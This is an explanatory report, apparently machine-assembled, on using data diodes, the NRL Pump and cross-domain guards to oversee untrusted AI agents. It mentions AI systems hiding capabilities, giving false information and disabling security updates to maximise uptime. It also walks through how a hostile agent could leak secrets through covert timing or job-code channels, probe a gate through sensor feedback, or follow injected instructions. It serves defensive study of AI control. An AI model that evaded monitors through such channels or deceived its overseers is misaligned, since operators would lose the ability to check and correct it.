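# Narrow one-way message interfaces for overseeing untrusted AI

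## What a narrow one-way interface is and what oversight needs from it

A narrow one-way message interface connects an AI system to the world so that the system can act only by sending short messages in a fixed format. The messages travel in one direction, a log records every message, and something other than the AI decides later what to do about them. Parts of the idea are decades older than language models. Military and industrial networks, for example, use data diodes, which are hardware links that pass data in only one direction. With AI, the purpose is oversight. If the system can output only messages, the overseer, meaning the people or programs that check what the system does, has only messages to check.

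Suppose a water company runs an AI agent (a language model that works through a task step by step, using software tools) at a large treatment plant. The agent reads the plant's sensors and the operators' shift notes to look for signs of trouble. It can respond only by filing a maintenance request, which it does by picking one of eight job codes. These include codes for sending a fitter to inspect a pump, ordering a new filter, and opening a relief valve to flush a pipe. A program called the gate checks each request. A separate component called the executor, which may be a work crew or control software, carries out the requests that pass.

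The same model becomes much more useful with an internet connection and a shell, a command line on which it can run any program. It can look up the pump's manual, write to the supplier and repair a faulty control script on the spot. But it can also wipe the sensor history or send the company's passwords to a stranger, and the overseer has to pick out the bad commands from an unlimited variety of harmless ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes how that can fail. The programming agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran ping, a tool for testing whether another computer is reachable, without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and put them into the address that ping looked up,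 and the lookup delivered the keys to the attacker.

### What each property gives the overseer

The plant's request channel is typed, append-only, asynchronous and one-way. These properties serve different purposes, and a channel can have some of them without the others.

A typed message must fit a format fixed in advance, such as a number in a range or one item from a list. If an agent can send only eight job codes, an overseer can work out the worst that each code could do before switching the agent on. Nobody could do that for every command an agent might send to a shell. But typing doesn't guarantee that a message is true, since a request to replace a clean filter fits the format as well as a request to replace a clogged one. The format may also be too loose to restrict much. A comments box that takes free text will accept anything, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that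 input can pass validation and still carry hostile instructions. That matters a good deal if another language model reads the comments.

An append-only log takes new entries and lets nobody change or remove old ones. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, includes a scenario that shows why this is needed. An insider asks an agent that installs security patches to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The guidance recommends keeping agents where they have no write access to logs. At the water plant, the gate therefore writes the log entry, and the agent has no access to the file.

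A log does not prevent harm, though. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of protection to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get the papers, but the next person to open the cabinet will see the damage. They added that computer systems rarely relied on such protection, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record of it. An append-only log solves this problem only while its own protection holds. Someone also has to read the log, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents' logs are often huge, repetitive and loosely structured. The narrow agent's log is easier to read because it has one short line per request, but those lines do not include the agent's reasons.

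The channel is asynchronous because the agent sends a request and continues without waiting for a reply. The gate can therefore hold a request for a minute or over a weekend without stalling the agent. This gives the overseer time to check requests, but only if the executor doesn't act on them as soon as they arrive. Even with a delay, the checking may not get done, since reviewing 1,000 requests at thirty seconds each would take one person eight hours and twenty minutes.

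A one-way request channel sends nothing back to the agent, not even notice that a request has failed. An agent with a shell, by contrast, gets an answer to every command, so it can probe for weaknesses by trial and error, and whoever controls the answers can influence it. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that a two-way tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the language model. But in *Covert Channels*, a US Naval Research Laboratory paper, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) observe that a sender who gets no acknowledgement cannot know whether a message arrived, and so cannot sensibly decide whether to resend it or give up. Adding an acknowledgement would create a return path, because the receiver can pass information by choosing when to send it.

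The plant example also shows how easily a one-way design can turn out to be a loop. The agent reads the sensors, so if it asks for the relief valve to open and the flow reading then changes, it learns that the valve was opened. The shift notes also still bring outside text to the model, no matter how its outgoing messages are handled.

### Error, hijacking and the system's own aims

An untrusted AI is one whose outputs the overseer assumes may be wrong, hijacked or deliberately harmful. Each of these can put the same request in the queue. The output may be wrong because the agent misread a drifting gauge and asked for the relief valve to open. It may be hijacked through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data a language model reads. For example, someone may have typed into the shift notes a sentence telling the agent to request a flush, and the model may take it for an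 instruction. Or the output may be deliberately harmful because training left the system with aims that its developers did not intend. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime, which might disable security updates because they cause restarts. It adds that some AI systems have given false information or hidden what they can do.

A rule about effects can cover all of these. If the executor refuses to open the valve above a certain pressure, the reason for the request doesn't matter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* bases its argument on this point, making no assumption about how the model behaves and placing the check outside the model.

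Defences aimed at one cause are much less likely to work against another. A filter that looks for planted instructions in the shift notes does nothing about a drifting gauge. A second copy of the model that reviews the first one's requests may catch a random misreading. But if both copies read the same planted sentence, they may both obey it, and if training gave both the same unwanted aim, the reviewer may approve requests that serve it. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar distinction fifty years ago when they refused to count features that only prevent mistakes as security.

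A gate that sometimes fails is also less protection against an attacker than against accidents. Suppose it stops 99 of every 100 bad requests. If the bad requests are accidents, one in a hundred gets through. An attacker will look for the kind that gets through and send that one. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) objects to checkers that are right only with some probability for this reason. AI control researchers make the harshest of these assumptions, that a model may be actively hostile, and study how to get useful work out of it anyway.

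### Ways round the channel

None of this helps if the agent has another way to act. Oversight therefore needs complete mediation, which means that every effect passes through the checked channel. Saltzer and Schroeder apply this condition to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and conclude that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. At the plant, if the executor reloads its queue from disk after a power cut and runs it without going back to the gate, anything that can write to that disk can open the valve.

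Shared services are a common gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident in which agents with no direct internet connection reached the internet through a service they were allowed to use. The service could make outside requests on their behalf, and nobody had recognized it as a route to the internet.

Mediation is easier to achieve for the narrow agent, but it is not automatic. Its trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, consists of the gate, the log, the executor and whatever keeps the agent off the rest of the network. For the agent with a shell, it is hard to decide where to put the check. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that agents turn a request in ordinary language straight into low-level actions. Rules about individual clicks and keystrokes break easily, and rules about intentions have nothing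 definite to check. The right permissions also change with each task. "Open the relief valve" is a single item on the narrow agent's job list, whereas many different shell commands could open the valve.

Even a perfectly mediated agent may leak. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examines how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program passes the data to nobody else. Even if the program can't write files or send messages, its owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can read the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the changes in speed a covert channel, meaning one not intended to carry information at all. *A Guide to Understanding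 Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) quotes the official American definition, which more broadly covers any channel that moves information in violation of the system's security policy.

The water plant's job codes could carry hidden information, just as the bill could. An accomplice who sees the work orders could read a secret encoded in the sequence of filter and pump inspection jobs, and could learn more from the timing of the requests. Hidden signals can also travel inwards, to the agent. Gligor describes a program that prints cheques and takes hidden instructions from a less trusted user. Similarly, a contractor able to vary the flow in one pipe could signal to the agent through its own sensor.

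Lampson's strictest remedy was to forbid the confined program to call any other program, which he judged quite impractical. He also proposed letting the customer dictate everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels or, with less effort, accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. The gate at the plant could release requests only on the hour, sorted by job code, to hide their exact timing and original order. Lampson also noted that a leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a badly done job, which leaves wrong results as evidence. If the fitter finds that the old filter is still clean, the log shows who ordered the new one. The log would also contain a password spelled out in plausible orders, but nothing would mark it as a password.

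Closing covert channels slows a system down. Steven Lipner concluded in 1975, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss, but that closing covert ones would reduce performance unreasonably. In Moskowitz and Kang's example, a database update goes ahead only if every participant agrees, so one participant can signal to another by vetoing. Random vetoes would hide the signal but also delay updates. If 15 participants each veto with probability *p*, an update needs 1/(1 − *p*)^15 attempts on average, which is about 5 when *p* is 0.1 and about 210 when *p* is 0.3.

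### How much a message can carry

The limit on what typed messages can leak is simple to calculate. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measured information by the logarithm of the number of messages a sender could have chosen. A message with *N* equally available values carries log₂ *N* bits, so one of eight job codes carries 3 bits. If the gate accepts 1,000 requests a day, the channel capacity, the most information the channel can carry, is

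1,000 × log₂ 8 = 3,000 bits a day, or 375 bytes.

That is roughly one short paragraph of plain text. An honest agent will convey less, because it will use some codes far more than others, but the overseer should count the maximum, since a hostile agent is free to use all of it. *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* describes information in this sense as concerning "what you could say".

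The figure covers only the job codes. A 200-character comments box that accepts only letters and spaces could carry up to 951 bits per request, as much as 317 requests carry without the box. If an accomplice can tell in which second of a given minute a request arrived, the choice of second can convey up to 5.9 more bits, nearly twice as many as the job code.

At 375 bytes a day, the plant's sensor archive is probably safe, because it would take lifetimes to get out, but a 256-bit encryption key needs only 86 requests, or about two hours. Moskowitz and Kang argued for this reason that capacity alone is a poor measure of danger. They imagined a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time to send and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 units, so the long-run rate falls to zero and the channel has no capacity by the usual measure, but it still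 delivers a 4-bit message in 15 units. They proposed also judging a channel by how long a message it can pass, how quickly and how accurately, and called this the small message criterion.

Capacity is an even worse guide to what a message can *do*. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and Weaver gave the example of a single bit that selects between the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes". One bit is enough because the receiver already holds both texts. One bit is also enough to tell an executor that controls a valve whether to open or shut it. On 7 April 2025 intruders gained remote control of a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway. ArcticToday's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* gives the flow as 500 litres a second for four hours, which comes to 7.2 million litres. Nobody was hurt, and SecurityWeek reported no danger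 to the surrounding area. No AI was involved, but the valve would have responded to the same command from any sender.

So the overseer has to limit harm at the executor, by checking what each value triggers. Eight codes are quick to review. Sequences take longer, because three requests in a row can take 512 forms, and flushing one pipe while another is shut for repair may do damage that neither job would do alone. The company could remove the valve from the list or have a person approve that one code. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval before any high-impact action, and says the designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need it.

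### Auditability, usefulness and latency

This report compares interfaces on three criteria. The first, auditability, is how much an overseer must examine, and how reliably, to know what the AI did and could have done. The overseer must also examine the trusted computing base, because an overseer who cannot inspect the gate must trust the log without verifying it. Saltzer and Schroeder linked auditability to narrowness, arguing that if each program has only the privileges its job requires, there are fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

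Usefulness is the share of the work that the AI can still do through the interface, measured against the same AI with wide access. The narrow agent does badly on this measure because it can report the faulty control script only if one of the eight codes happens to fit, and it can't fix the script. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as a trade-off that recurs with every task, because more access generally means better performance. The Australian Signals Directorate puts containment ahead of efficiency until security methods for agents mature. That seems right for operating a valve but rather strict for ordering filters.

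Latency is the time between sending a message and its taking effect, including any wait for a check. A request about a filter can wait until Monday, but a gate that holds a request about a burst pipe overnight does harm by delaying the repair. The company might add a ninth code, "urgent", which skips the queue, but a hijacked agent would choose that code.

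## Data diodes and the Network Pump

The simplest data diode is a modified optical fibre connection. An ordinary connection has a transmitter and a receiver at each end, so light can travel both ways. In a diode, the sending side has only a transmitter and the other side has only a receiver. No program running on the receiving side can send light back through the fibre, because that side has no transmitter.

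The overseer therefore doesn't need to trust any software to keep the data moving one way. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it follows stored rules, which an intruder who takes over the firewall can change. An attacker who controlled every computer on both sides of an optical diode still couldn't send one bit backwards through it. The overseer does have to trust the hardware and its installation, though an inspector can check on site that the device is the right way round and that no second cable runs beside it. Some products sold as diodes enforce the direction with a small, specialised operating system, so their trusted computing base includes software.

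Governments developed the first data diodes in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly to bring files into secret networks without letting secrets out. Power stations and factories usually point them the other way, so that readings can leave the control network and intruders can't get in. The water plant could put one between its sensors and the AI agent, so that the agent can receive readings but can't reach the controls. It could put another between the agent and the gate, so that the agent can file requests but receive no replies.

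### Sending without acknowledgements

Most network software needs replies to work. TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers and much web traffic, opens a connection by sending a request and waiting for the other computer to answer. No answer can come back through a diode, so the connection never opens. Operators solve this by putting a relay computer on each side. The first relay opens a normal TCP connection with the source, takes out the data and sends it through the diode in a simpler format. The second relay opens a new connection with the destination. The source still gets acknowledgements, but they come from the first relay, which cannot tell whether anything crossed the diode.

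Kang and Moskowitz point out in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993) that a sender without acknowledgements will keep sending even if the receiver has crashed. Letting the receiver fetch messages from the sender's memory is no better, because the sender gets no signal that it can safely delete a message. If the receiver checks once every ten seconds, the sender risks losing messages if it posts more than one every ten seconds.

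The crudest remedy is to send everything several times. If the link loses each packet independently with probability *p*, it loses all *n* copies of a packet with probability *p*^*n*. Suppose *p* is 1% and a file fills 10,000 packets. If the file is sent once, about 100 of them will be lost. With three copies, the chance of losing any given packet is 0.01³, or one in a million, and the whole file arrives intact about 99 times in 100. But the link has to carry three times the traffic.

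Error-correcting codes are more reliable and add less traffic. The sender can divide the file into blocks of 100 packets and compute ten extra packets for each block, so that any 100 of the 110 are enough to rebuild it. A block fails only if it loses 11 or more packets, which happens about 1.7 times in 100 million. The chance of losing any part of the file falls to roughly 1 in 600,000, while traffic increases by 10%.

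Both calculations assume independent losses, but real losses often occur in bursts. If the receiver restarts and is off for thirty seconds, it misses every copy sent in that time. Spreading the copies out helps but adds latency. When the messages are requests, repetition can also cause duplicate actions, such as buying three filters when the agent ordered one. Numbering the requests solves this and lets the gate detect gaps. If requests 41 and 43 arrive without 42, the gate can alert a person, though it can't signal the agent to resend 42.

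### Why a plain acknowledgement leaks

The Naval Research Laboratory built the Network Pump to return acknowledgements while leaking as little information as possible. It is meant for military systems in which information may pass only from a less secret "low" network to a more secret "high" one.

Even if the high side can return only a bare acknowledgement with no room for data, a hostile program there can still signal through the timing of its replies. For example, it can agree with an accomplice on the low side that a reply after an interval *t* means 0 and a reply after 2*t* means 1. This is a covert timing channel, like the changes in speed that Lampson described.

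Kang and Moskowitz calculated how much this channel can carry. Let *N*(*k*) be the number of different sequences of 0s and 1s that take a total time *k* to send. The last symbol took either *t* or 2*t*, so

*N*(*k*) = *N*(*k* − *t*) + *N*(*k* − 2*t*).

The same rule generates the Fibonacci numbers, and it makes *N* grow by a factor of about 1.618 in every interval. The channel capacity is therefore log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per interval. Adding more delays to the code (3*t*, 4*t* and so on) raises the capacity towards 1 bit per interval. The interval cannot be shorter than *T*, the fixed time it takes to send a message and get an acknowledgement, so the leak is at most 1/*T* bits per unit of time. If *T* is one millisecond, the limit is 1,000 bits a second.

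An untrusted AI could itself be the hostile program on the high side. Suppose an agent holds a utility's confidential drawings and receives public safety bulletins over a network link. If it can influence how quickly its computer acknowledges each bulletin, it can leak the drawings to the sender by encoding them in the delays.

### The Pump, step by step

The Pump sits between the two networks and handles acknowledgements separately on each side. The low-side sender passes a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer, a queue with a fixed number of places. After a random delay, the Pump acknowledges the message and the sender can delete its copy. Meanwhile, the Pump forwards messages in order to the high-side receiver. The receiver acknowledges each one to the Pump, which then frees the message's place in the buffer but does not pass the acknowledgement on to the sender.

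The sender learns only that the Pump has stored its message, which is enough because the Pump then takes responsibility for delivery. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes a network version of the Pump whose buffer survives power cuts. An AI agent filing requests through such a device could learn from the acknowledgement when to stop resending a request, but not whether the gate had approved it.

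The buffer alone doesn't close the timing channel. If the receiver stops collecting messages, the buffer fills up and the Pump can't store another message until the receiver makes room, so the receiver controls the timing again. The random delay is meant to keep the buffer from filling. The Pump keeps a moving average of how long the receiver took to acknowledge its last *m* messages, and sets the mean of the random delay so that the sender waits about as long. If the receiver has recently averaged 20 milliseconds and the fixed overhead is 1 millisecond, the mean delay is 19 milliseconds as long as the buffer has room. A longer delay would leave the receiver idle, and a shorter one would let messages pile up. When nobody is trying to leak anything, the delay barely reduces performance, because a slow receiver would hold the sender to the same pace anyway.

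A hostile receiver now has a harder job. It has to go slowly to fill the buffer, but going slowly raises the average, which slows the sender too. In one strategy that Kang and Moskowitz consider, the receiver first acknowledges *m* messages quickly to bring the average down, then stalls for just as long so that the buffer can fill, and only then sends a symbol. Each symbol takes at least 2*m* + 1 intervals. For the Pump as a whole they give a worst-case bound of

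1/(*b* × *T*) bits per unit of time,

where *b* is the number of places in the buffer. A buffer with 100 places cuts the leak from 1,000 bits a second to 10.

At ten bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key can still leak through in 26 seconds. Moskowitz and Kang proposed the small message criterion a year later with this sort of leak in mind.

The bound is also less firm than the formula suggests. Kang and Moskowitz argued for it by working through three strategies, but did not prove that no other strategy could do better. For the third, in which the receiver signals by shifting the moving average itself, they wrote only that they "feel" the bound holds. The random delay is another weak point. They drew it from an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, because a receiver could send an unmistakable signal by waiting longer than any limit. But they conceded that a real device has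 to cap the delay. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011) presents a signalling scheme that leaks only a finite number of bits if the delays have no upper limit, but can leak indefinitely if they do.

*Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems* (1997) introduces the Quantized Pump, a rival design that gives up some speed in return for a provable bound. It changes the sending rate in set steps. One version reached 90% of the throughput of an ordinary store-and-forward relay, and another, with a smaller maximum buffer, reached 45%.

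The network version of the original Pump can also leak through failed connections, because it has to tell the sender when a connection has failed, and a hostile receiver can make connections fail on purpose. Kang and colleagues impose a minimum wait before reconnection, which limits this leak to roughly one bit per connection per wait. With ten connections and a one-minute wait, that is about 10 bits a minute. The Pump also logs connections that fail often, so a receiver that caused many failures would stand out. The Naval Research Laboratory's *History and Heritage* page describes the Pump as working "without leakage of information from the high network to the low network", which is more than its designers claimed.

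A Pump also requires much more trust than a diode, because it relies on software to keep the two sides apart. Its designers put the code that talks to each side in separate modules and planned to check the result with simulations, formal proofs and tests. They also kept error recovery to a minimum, because more elaborate recovery would make the Pump harder to verify. An administrator must register every program that may use the Pump and list which pairs may connect. However, the 1997 version had no strong way to stop one program from posing as another. The designers thought that digitally signing every message would be too slow, so they relied on audits to expose impostors. This is a weakness for an overseer who needs to know which agent sent a request.

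### Nuclear and industrial plants

Plants that only want to send readings out have less use for the Pump's acknowledgements, and a plain diode gives them a stronger guarantee. In Regulatory Guide 5.96 of March 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggests, but does not require, diodes as one way to limit how far a protected zone's network extends. In 2013, a working group led by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI was stricter about the most critical industrial networks, such as those for railway switching. It allowed only one-way technology to link them to less critical networks, which ruled out firewalls.

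A nuclear operator that installs a diode still has to check the equipment behind it. In a 2022 draft of its Regulatory Guide 5.71, the NRC counted that equipment as indirectly connected, along with equipment that staff update with files carried on thumb drives. It advised operators to trace every connection from end to end and assess whether the controls along the way, including diodes, work. Even a machine with no network connection can pick up malicious code from a disk or a diagnostic tool. Because a diode secures only one cable, complete mediation also depends on finding all the other routes.

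### The 2025 guidance on AI in control systems

On 3 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run pumps, turbines and other physical equipment. The agencies recommend that the plant push data out to the AI without giving the AI standing access. They would rather the plant send selected measurements or summaries than open up its control network. Where data has to reach a business network, they advise one-way transfers and audited staging buffers, which hold data in transit. These measures are meant to keep the AI from becoming a permanent route for attacks on the plant.

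A plant can follow this advice without a diode. A program inside the plant can push data out by opening an ordinary TCP connection and uploading a file every minute. But the program also receives acknowledgements from the AI's side, and if it has a security flaw, an attack could arrive over the same connection. A plant that distrusts the AI itself, as well as the people who might hack it, has good reason to prefer a hardware diode.

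CISA and its partners are also cautious about what comes back from the AI. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models can invent plausible but false information. They want a human in the loop wherever AI actively controls equipment, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Their example of good monitoring is a maintenance system that can read plant data but not change it. The system produces recommendations, and a timestamped log records its inputs and outputs. They suggest feeding such recommendations into the plant's existing process for approving changes. The water plant's agent would fit that pattern if staff reviewed its requests, but not if control software opened the relief valve automatically.

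An outward-pointing diode does not keep the exported data secret. The guidance notes that network diagrams and equipment inventories stay valuable to attackers for a long time, and that even voltage or flow readings can reveal what a site is doing. A model trained on such readings may retain them. Some manufacturers build AI into control equipment that may need an internet connection, which could create a new path around the diode. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether the supplier can run the product on site.

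### Two diodes make a loop

A diode controls which way data flows but does not filter its content. It would carry an instruction planted in the shift notes to the agent as readily as a pressure reading. A diode that let data into the dam at Bremanger would have delivered the command that opened the valve. The Pump is not much more selective. Each message starts with a seven-byte header giving its length, its type and some identifying details, but the data after the header can be anything.

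This becomes a serious limit when an AI must both receive and send, as most useful agents must. At the water plant, one diode can bring sensor readings to the agent and a second can carry its requests to the gate. Each blocks traffic in the wrong direction, but together they form a two-way link. If relay programs used the second diode to acknowledge what came over the first, TCP would work again, and so would anything that runs on it, including remote login. Some products already combine several diodes to pass web requests and replies between networks. The protection then depends on trusting the software that decides what to send through each diode, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

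Even without such relays, the sensor readings give the agent feedback on its requests. A hijacked agent could vary those requests, watch which ones changed the flow, and gradually work out what the gate lets through. EPRI, the American electric power industry's research institute, includes among its isolation techniques the condition that no feedback loop may affect the functions of the operational network, which rules out such experiments. The agent breaks that condition once control software carries out its requests automatically.

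The water company could have a person decide on each request, but this would take up that person's time. It could delay the sensor readings by a day, but then the agent couldn't spot a burst pipe in time. Or it could leave the readings unrestricted and keep the requests so narrow that software can check every one. The eight job codes are narrow enough, but a diode can't check them, so the company would also need a cross-domain guard, which inspects each message before releasing it.

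## Cross-domain guards that check and release messages

A cross-domain guard is a computer between two networks that releases a message from one to the other only if the message passes a fixed set of checks. Armed forces began building guards in the late 1970s, mainly to send selected information out of classified systems. One early model exported email only after a person had reviewed it. A guard is often the main part of a larger "cross-domain solution" that also includes diodes, file filters and logging, though people use the two terms loosely.

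A firewall also sits between networks, but it mainly decides which computers may connect and which services they may use. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department presentation by Burhan Adam (2024), explains that a firewall blocks communication that is normally allowed, while a guard allows communication that is normally blocked. Most firewalls forward network packets once their rules allow a connection, but a guard forwards none. It examines the content of each message and can lower a message's classification by removing the sensitive parts.

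At the water plant, a firewall could limit the AI agent to a single connection to the program that handles its requests, but the agent could still send that program anything. A guard would reject everything except the eight job codes.

### One message, step by step

Radiant Mercury, a guard developed by Lockheed Martin and used mainly by the US Navy, handles messages such as a warship's position report sent from a secret network to an allied navy on a less secret one. These military messages have fixed formats, with a set place for each piece of information, and the guard applies its operators' rules to each field. A simplified position report might contain the ship's number, the time, latitude, longitude, a classification and a line for remarks.

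The guard first terminates the network connection, as the relay in front of a data diode does, and keeps only the data. The ship's computer never connects to the allied network, so it can't attack the computers there with malformed packets.

Next, the guard extracts the field values and writes a new message containing only the fields its rules allow. It might leave out the remarks, and any stray bytes in the original are lost. It can also make values less precise. If the ship reports latitude and longitude to the nearest minute, there are 10,801 × 21,600 possible pairs, or about 27.8 bits. Rounding to whole degrees leaves 181 × 360 pairs, or about 16 bits. The rounding can shift the ship's latitude by up to 30 nautical miles, which hides its exact position from the ally. It also removes 11.8 bits in which a hostile program could have hidden information.

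The guard then checks the new message's syntax. For example, the latitude must be a whole number from −90 to 90, and nothing may follow the last field. After that, the guard checks the meaning. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) recommends that fixed-format messages include a classification field so the guard can confirm that the destination may receive them. A guard could also compare the report with the previous one and reject it if the ship appears to have moved 500 miles in an hour.

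An approved message crosses to the other network through a diode or another one-way path. Any replies from the allies take a separate path with its own checks. The guard logs each decision. Under Australia's current rules, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) updated in June, staff responsible for secret networks must compare a sample of logged events with the release policy at least every three months. This can reveal a badly written rule in the guard, even if the guard has applied it correctly to every message.

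### Transform, then verify

Position reports suit a guard because they are simple by design. Most office documents are much harder to check. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed such documents in its pattern for safely importing data, which splits the work into transformation and verification.

The transformer opens the complex file and converts its content into a simple format. A malicious file may exploit a flaw in the transformer and take it over, so the transformer belongs on the less trusted side, where the designers can assume that an attacker controls it. The verifier receives only the simple version and checks it without relying on anything the transformer reports. If a hijacked transformer sends data that doesn't fit the simple format, the verifier rejects it.

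The verifier's job is simple enough that manufacturers can build it in hardware. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a product that transforms files in software and verifies them on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), another supplier's brochure, outlines a similar arrangement in which hardware checks the data's structure before a further check that the data makes sense for the receiving application.

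Antivirus software works the other way round, by looking for signs of known attacks and letting the rest through, so it can miss new attacks. It also needs regular updates. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure for departments that run isolated networks, points out that the channel that delivers those updates may be a security risk.

Transformation loses information. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples include turning a presentation into images, a spreadsheet into comma-separated values and a PDF into plain text. The spreadsheet's recipient gets the numbers but not the formulas or charts. That loss may be acceptable for a table of pump pressures but not for a financial model.

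The NCSC is retiring its original import and export patterns and plans to publish new ones over time, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) treats cross-domain security as a sequence of functions along the data's whole route, each adding confidence in the data, rather than as a single appliance between two networks. Separating transformation from verification would still make sense within such a sequence.

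### Why narrow formats are easier to check

Language-theoretic security, a branch of computer security that grew up around 2011, offers an explanation of why some formats are much easier to check than others. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, like the set of grammatical sentences. The part of the program that accepts or rejects input is then a machine for recognising that language. The more complicated the language, the more powerful the machine has to be, and the harder it is to be sure that it is right.

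The simplest languages are the regular ones. A finite-state machine can recognise them by reading one character at a time, with a fixed number of states and no memory except its current state. Sassaman and colleagues note that fixed-length formats are regular. Suppose a valid request is a job code from 1 to 8 followed by a two-digit pump number. The machine needs a starting state, a state for each of the three characters it accepts, and a rejection state. An inspector can check all five by hand.

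Context-free languages allow nesting, such as brackets inside brackets. The machine needs a stack, a memory where it records each opening bracket and crosses it off when the matching closing bracket arrives. It can still always reach a correct answer.

Many network protocols and file formats are more complicated than this because one part of the message determines the structure of another. A length field, for example, tells the receiver where the next field ends. Programmers often forget to check that these parts agree. The Heartbleed vulnerability let attackers read a server's memory by sending a message that declared more data than it contained. The server's reply included whatever lay next to the message in memory. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus therefore recommends writing a machine-readable model of the whole format, including the relationships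 between fields, and automatically generating the checking code from it. He advises against writing parsers by hand in systems that need high assurance.

He also advises against "input sanitization", which means searching a message for dangerous pieces and altering them. If a filter at the water plant deleted the word "open" wherever it appeared, an attacker could send "opopenen", and the deletion would leave "open". Rejecting the whole message avoids this problem.

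A parser can decide whether a script is grammatical, but the guard has to determine what the script will do, and no program can determine this for every script. Suppose a perfect checker could read any script and correctly answer whether it will ever open the relief valve. An attacker could write a script that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the script's own text. The script stops without opening the valve if the checker answers that it will open it, and opens the valve if the checker answers that it won't. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

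Despite the proof, a guard can still accept the scripts it can prove harmless and refuse the rest, but it will then refuse some harmless ones too. It can also run a script in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and watch what happens, as the Australian rules require for executable files entering a network. But a script that does no harm during the test may still do harm a week later.

A PDF can contain JavaScript, which is one reason *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), a report by Sassaman and colleagues, lists PDF as an exception to the rule that well-specified formats are decidable. A guard can convert the PDF to plain text or refuse any PDF that contains code. It can check every field of a position report directly. The safest policy for scripts is to refuse them all and offer the sender a list of permitted requests, each of which runs code that someone has already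 reviewed.

Sassaman and colleagues recommend much the same for databases. In an injection attack, someone types text into a web form, and the application passes that text to its database as part of a command. The command is valid in the database's language, but the application was never supposed to send it. They recommend defining a smaller language that contains only the commands the application needs. The water plant's eight job codes are an extreme example of such a language.

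The guard and the receiver must also interpret a message the same way. Security researchers showed how this can fail with the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. They considered a certificate that listed several names, starting with the attacker's own site and ending with an asterisk. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, returned only the first name, but Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for two banks listed after it, and Firefox accepted it for any site. A guard that relied on OpenSSL would have approved a certificate that let the attacker impersonate a bank. A program can test whether two parsers accept exactly the same inputs if the language is simple, but no general test exists for more complicated languages.

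### Human reviewers and hidden data

When software can't judge whether a document is safe to release, many organisations ask a person. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that a trustworthy source, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, review and authorise data before it leaves a secret or top secret system. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB (2025), requires a strictly limited list of such people and an accreditation authority's approval.

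A reviewer can judge things that a format check can't, such as whether a paragraph about a training exercise reveals a planned operation. But the reviewer normally sees only what appears on screen. A word-processor file may retain deleted sentences in its revision history, and a black rectangle drawn over a name in a PDF may leave the name underneath, where anyone can copy it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they can get worse as documents become longer or more frequent. It wants the review process to reveal hidden content to someone who knows the subject. Even then, a tired reviewer may approve a document after only glancing at the title.

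Deliberately hidden data is harder still. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels stores three brightness values for each pixel. A sender can hide 3 million bits by changing the lowest bit of each value, and a person would see no difference. At 1,000 requests a day, the water plant's agent would need 1,000 days to send as much in job codes. The guard could overwrite those lowest bits or convert the image to another format, but a sender who expects this can hide the data in larger features, such as the exact position of objects in a diagram. The Australian Signals Directorate concludes that a guard handling complex data can reduce the bandwidth of hidden channels but is unlikely to eliminate them.

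### Raise the Bar and the cost of a guard

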